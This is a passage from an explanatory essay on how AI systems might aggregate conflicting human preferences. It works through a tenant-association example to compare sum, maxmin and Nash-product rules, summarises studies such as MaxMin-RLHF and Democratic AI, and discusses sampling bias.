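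In one test, 15 simulated firefighters had five different sets of weights for professional practice and saving lives at all costs. The algorithm found four or five groups and predicted 97% of the agents' overall preferences on new comparisons, compared with 92% for an earlier method. In another test, 28 simulated drivers had 14 different sets of weights for reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The algorithm found four to six groups and predicted 91% of their preferences, compared with 89% for the earlier method. The gains are small, and the tests favoured the algorithm because the simulated agents all gave each value the same meaning. Tenants may disagree about what counts as a safe building, not just about how much safety matters.

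Separate models also only postpone the decision when everyone must share one result. They help when each group can have its own, for example if some tenants want repairs done early in the morning and others in the evening, but not when the tenants must choose a roof they all share. Even if the association gave X to the 55 and Y to the 45, the strangers paired with selfish tenants would get 2 euros and the others 6 because of the tenants' preferences, not their own.

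Letting people decide their own affairs can also conflict with following unanimous preferences when people care about each other's affairs. Stanford retells a 1970 example by the economist Amartya Sen. A prudish person most wants nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides for himself, the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

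### What people consider a good compromise

If the association must make one decision, it could look for a compromise using one of three common rules. The first maximises the sum of utilities. The second maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. The third maximises the product of the utilities, called the Nash product, so doubling one person's utility counts as much as doubling anyone else's.

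The Nash product solves the problem of scale. If we double the utilities of the 55 selfish tenants, the products for X and Y grow by the same factor, so Y still wins. But the rule needs a zero point for each person, usually what they would have without an agreement. If nobody would have anything, Y wins. If each tenant would keep 5 euros and each stranger would get nothing, we should multiply people's gains over those amounts, and X wins. The association would have to settle what its tenants are entitled to before it could use the rule.

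Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States which rule's recommendation they preferred. Participants imagined a health department choosing between three proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would lower the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another would lower it by $51 for all three. The savings from the first proposal have a larger sum, $203 against $153, but those from the second have a much larger product.

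When the rules disagreed, participants chose as follows, depending on whether they saw charts of the proposals:

| | Bar charts | 3D charts | Both | No charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the largest product | 76% | 67% | 73% | 54% |
| Chose the largest sum | 12% | 18% | 11% | 17% |

People who saw the bar charts chose the largest product most often, even though the areas in the charts corresponded to the sum, which could have pushed people towards it. Participants also preferred the product to the worst-off rule when the two disagreed, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality. This is good evidence that adding up benefits doesn't match what people mean by a compromise.

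The study by Moore and colleagues is weaker evidence about what a system should do. They asked participants for the "best compromise", which may already suggest that every group should get something. The participants had nothing at stake. The task was also hard without charts. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues also gave the groups' benefits as numbers on a common scale, which the association does not have.

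The choice of rule may matter less often than these scenarios suggest. Moore and colleagues compared the sum and the product on three existing datasets of value conflicts, and the two rules gave different answers in 15% of cases in one dataset and about 1% in the other two. The association can sometimes reduce the conflict by adding options. If it could also give the tenant 7 euros and the stranger 5, the selfish tenants would score this option 7 and the others 5.4. It would be nobody's first choice, but it would win on the original sum, with 628, and on the product when the zero point is receiving nothing. With the doubled scale it would lose to X by only 1,013 to 1,024, so a wrong guess about the scale would do little harm.

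### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues build the worst-off rule into training. They first sort people's comparisons into groups, then train a language model to do as well as possible for the group with the lowest learned reward. In the Pell Grant case, this could protect the poorer students if the algorithm put their comparisons in a separate group.

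The rule still depends on comparing different people's utilities. On the original scale, the worst-off tenants score 3.2 under X and 6 under Y, so the rule picks Y. If we divide the selfish tenants' utilities by four, they become the worst-off under both options, with 2 under X and 1.5 under Y, and the rule picks X. The rule also ignores group size, so a few tenants who are hard to please could determine every decision. Evidence about whether people want such a rule is mixed. Participants behind the veil of ignorance often chose to help the worst-off, but Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total.

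### Letting people vote on the rule

A system can propose rules and let people vote on them after experiencing the results, instead of working out a fair rule from people's preferences. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Groups of four played a version of the public-goods game for money. Some players started with more than others, and different rules divided the pot among the group.

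Suppose Anna has 10 coins and puts 5 into a shared pot, Ben has 2 and puts in both, and the pot grows from 7 coins to 11.2. Dividing the pot equally gives each of them 5.6. Dividing it in proportion to the coins each contributed gives Anna 8 and Ben 3.2. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each contributed gives Anna about 3.7 and Ben about 7.5, because Anna gave half of her coins and Ben gave all of his.

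The researchers trained simulated players on how people had played and voted, and an AI system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. The rule it found was close to the third rule, but returned very little to players who contributed only a small share of what they had. When real people played under this rule and under rules that humans had designed, a majority voted for the AI's rule.

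Voting avoids comparing utilities, because it needs only each person's preference between two rules. People had also played under both rules for real money, so their votes were better informed than opinions about a formula. But majority voting has the same weakness here as it had with the 100 tenants. If one player starts out richer than most, a rule can win by taking from that player, whether or not this is fair. The vote was also about a small game among strangers, and the same rule might lose in a building where people know why a neighbour couldn't contribute.

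A system could also share influence instead of giving it all to the majority. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) simulated traffic lights at a crossing where drivers vote every five seconds on the lights' goal, such as fewer stops or less waiting. One version follows only the winning goal, while another weights each goal by its share of the votes. To combine the goals, the system first rescales its scores for each one to between 0 and 1, so it too has to assume a common scale. The association could avoid this assumption by taking turns, choosing X in 55 of 100 similar decisions and Y in the other 45.

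### Who is in the sample

All these rules count only the people whose preferences reach the system. Suppose 15 of the 45 tenants who prefer Y miss the association's games because they work in the evenings. The average β of the remaining 85 tenants is 0.28, which selects X, and the sum of their utilities now favours X by 536 to 510, even though no tenant's preferences have changed and the rules are the same.

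The association can partly correct for this. If it knows from its records that 45 tenants work evenings or weekends, and only 30 of them took part, it can count each of the 30 as one and a half people. That works only if the missing tenants resemble those who came, and only for differences it has on record. In the Pell Grant case, the developers would have to know which users come from poor families, and weighting cannot help a group with no members in the data.

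The studies in this section are all limited by whose preferences they include. Moore and colleagues surveyed only American adults, and note that people elsewhere may prefer other compromises. Stanford points out that with chatbots, the result depends on which annotators compare which replies. At the simulated crossing, only the drivers approaching the lights can vote, so someone who avoids the road because of the long waits has no say.

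Half of the people affected by the 100 tenants' decision have no say in it. These are the 100 strangers, who receive 2 euros under X and 6 under Y and, like the receiver in any dictator game, cannot influence the choice. If they could vote and cared only about their own money, Y would win by 145 votes to 55.
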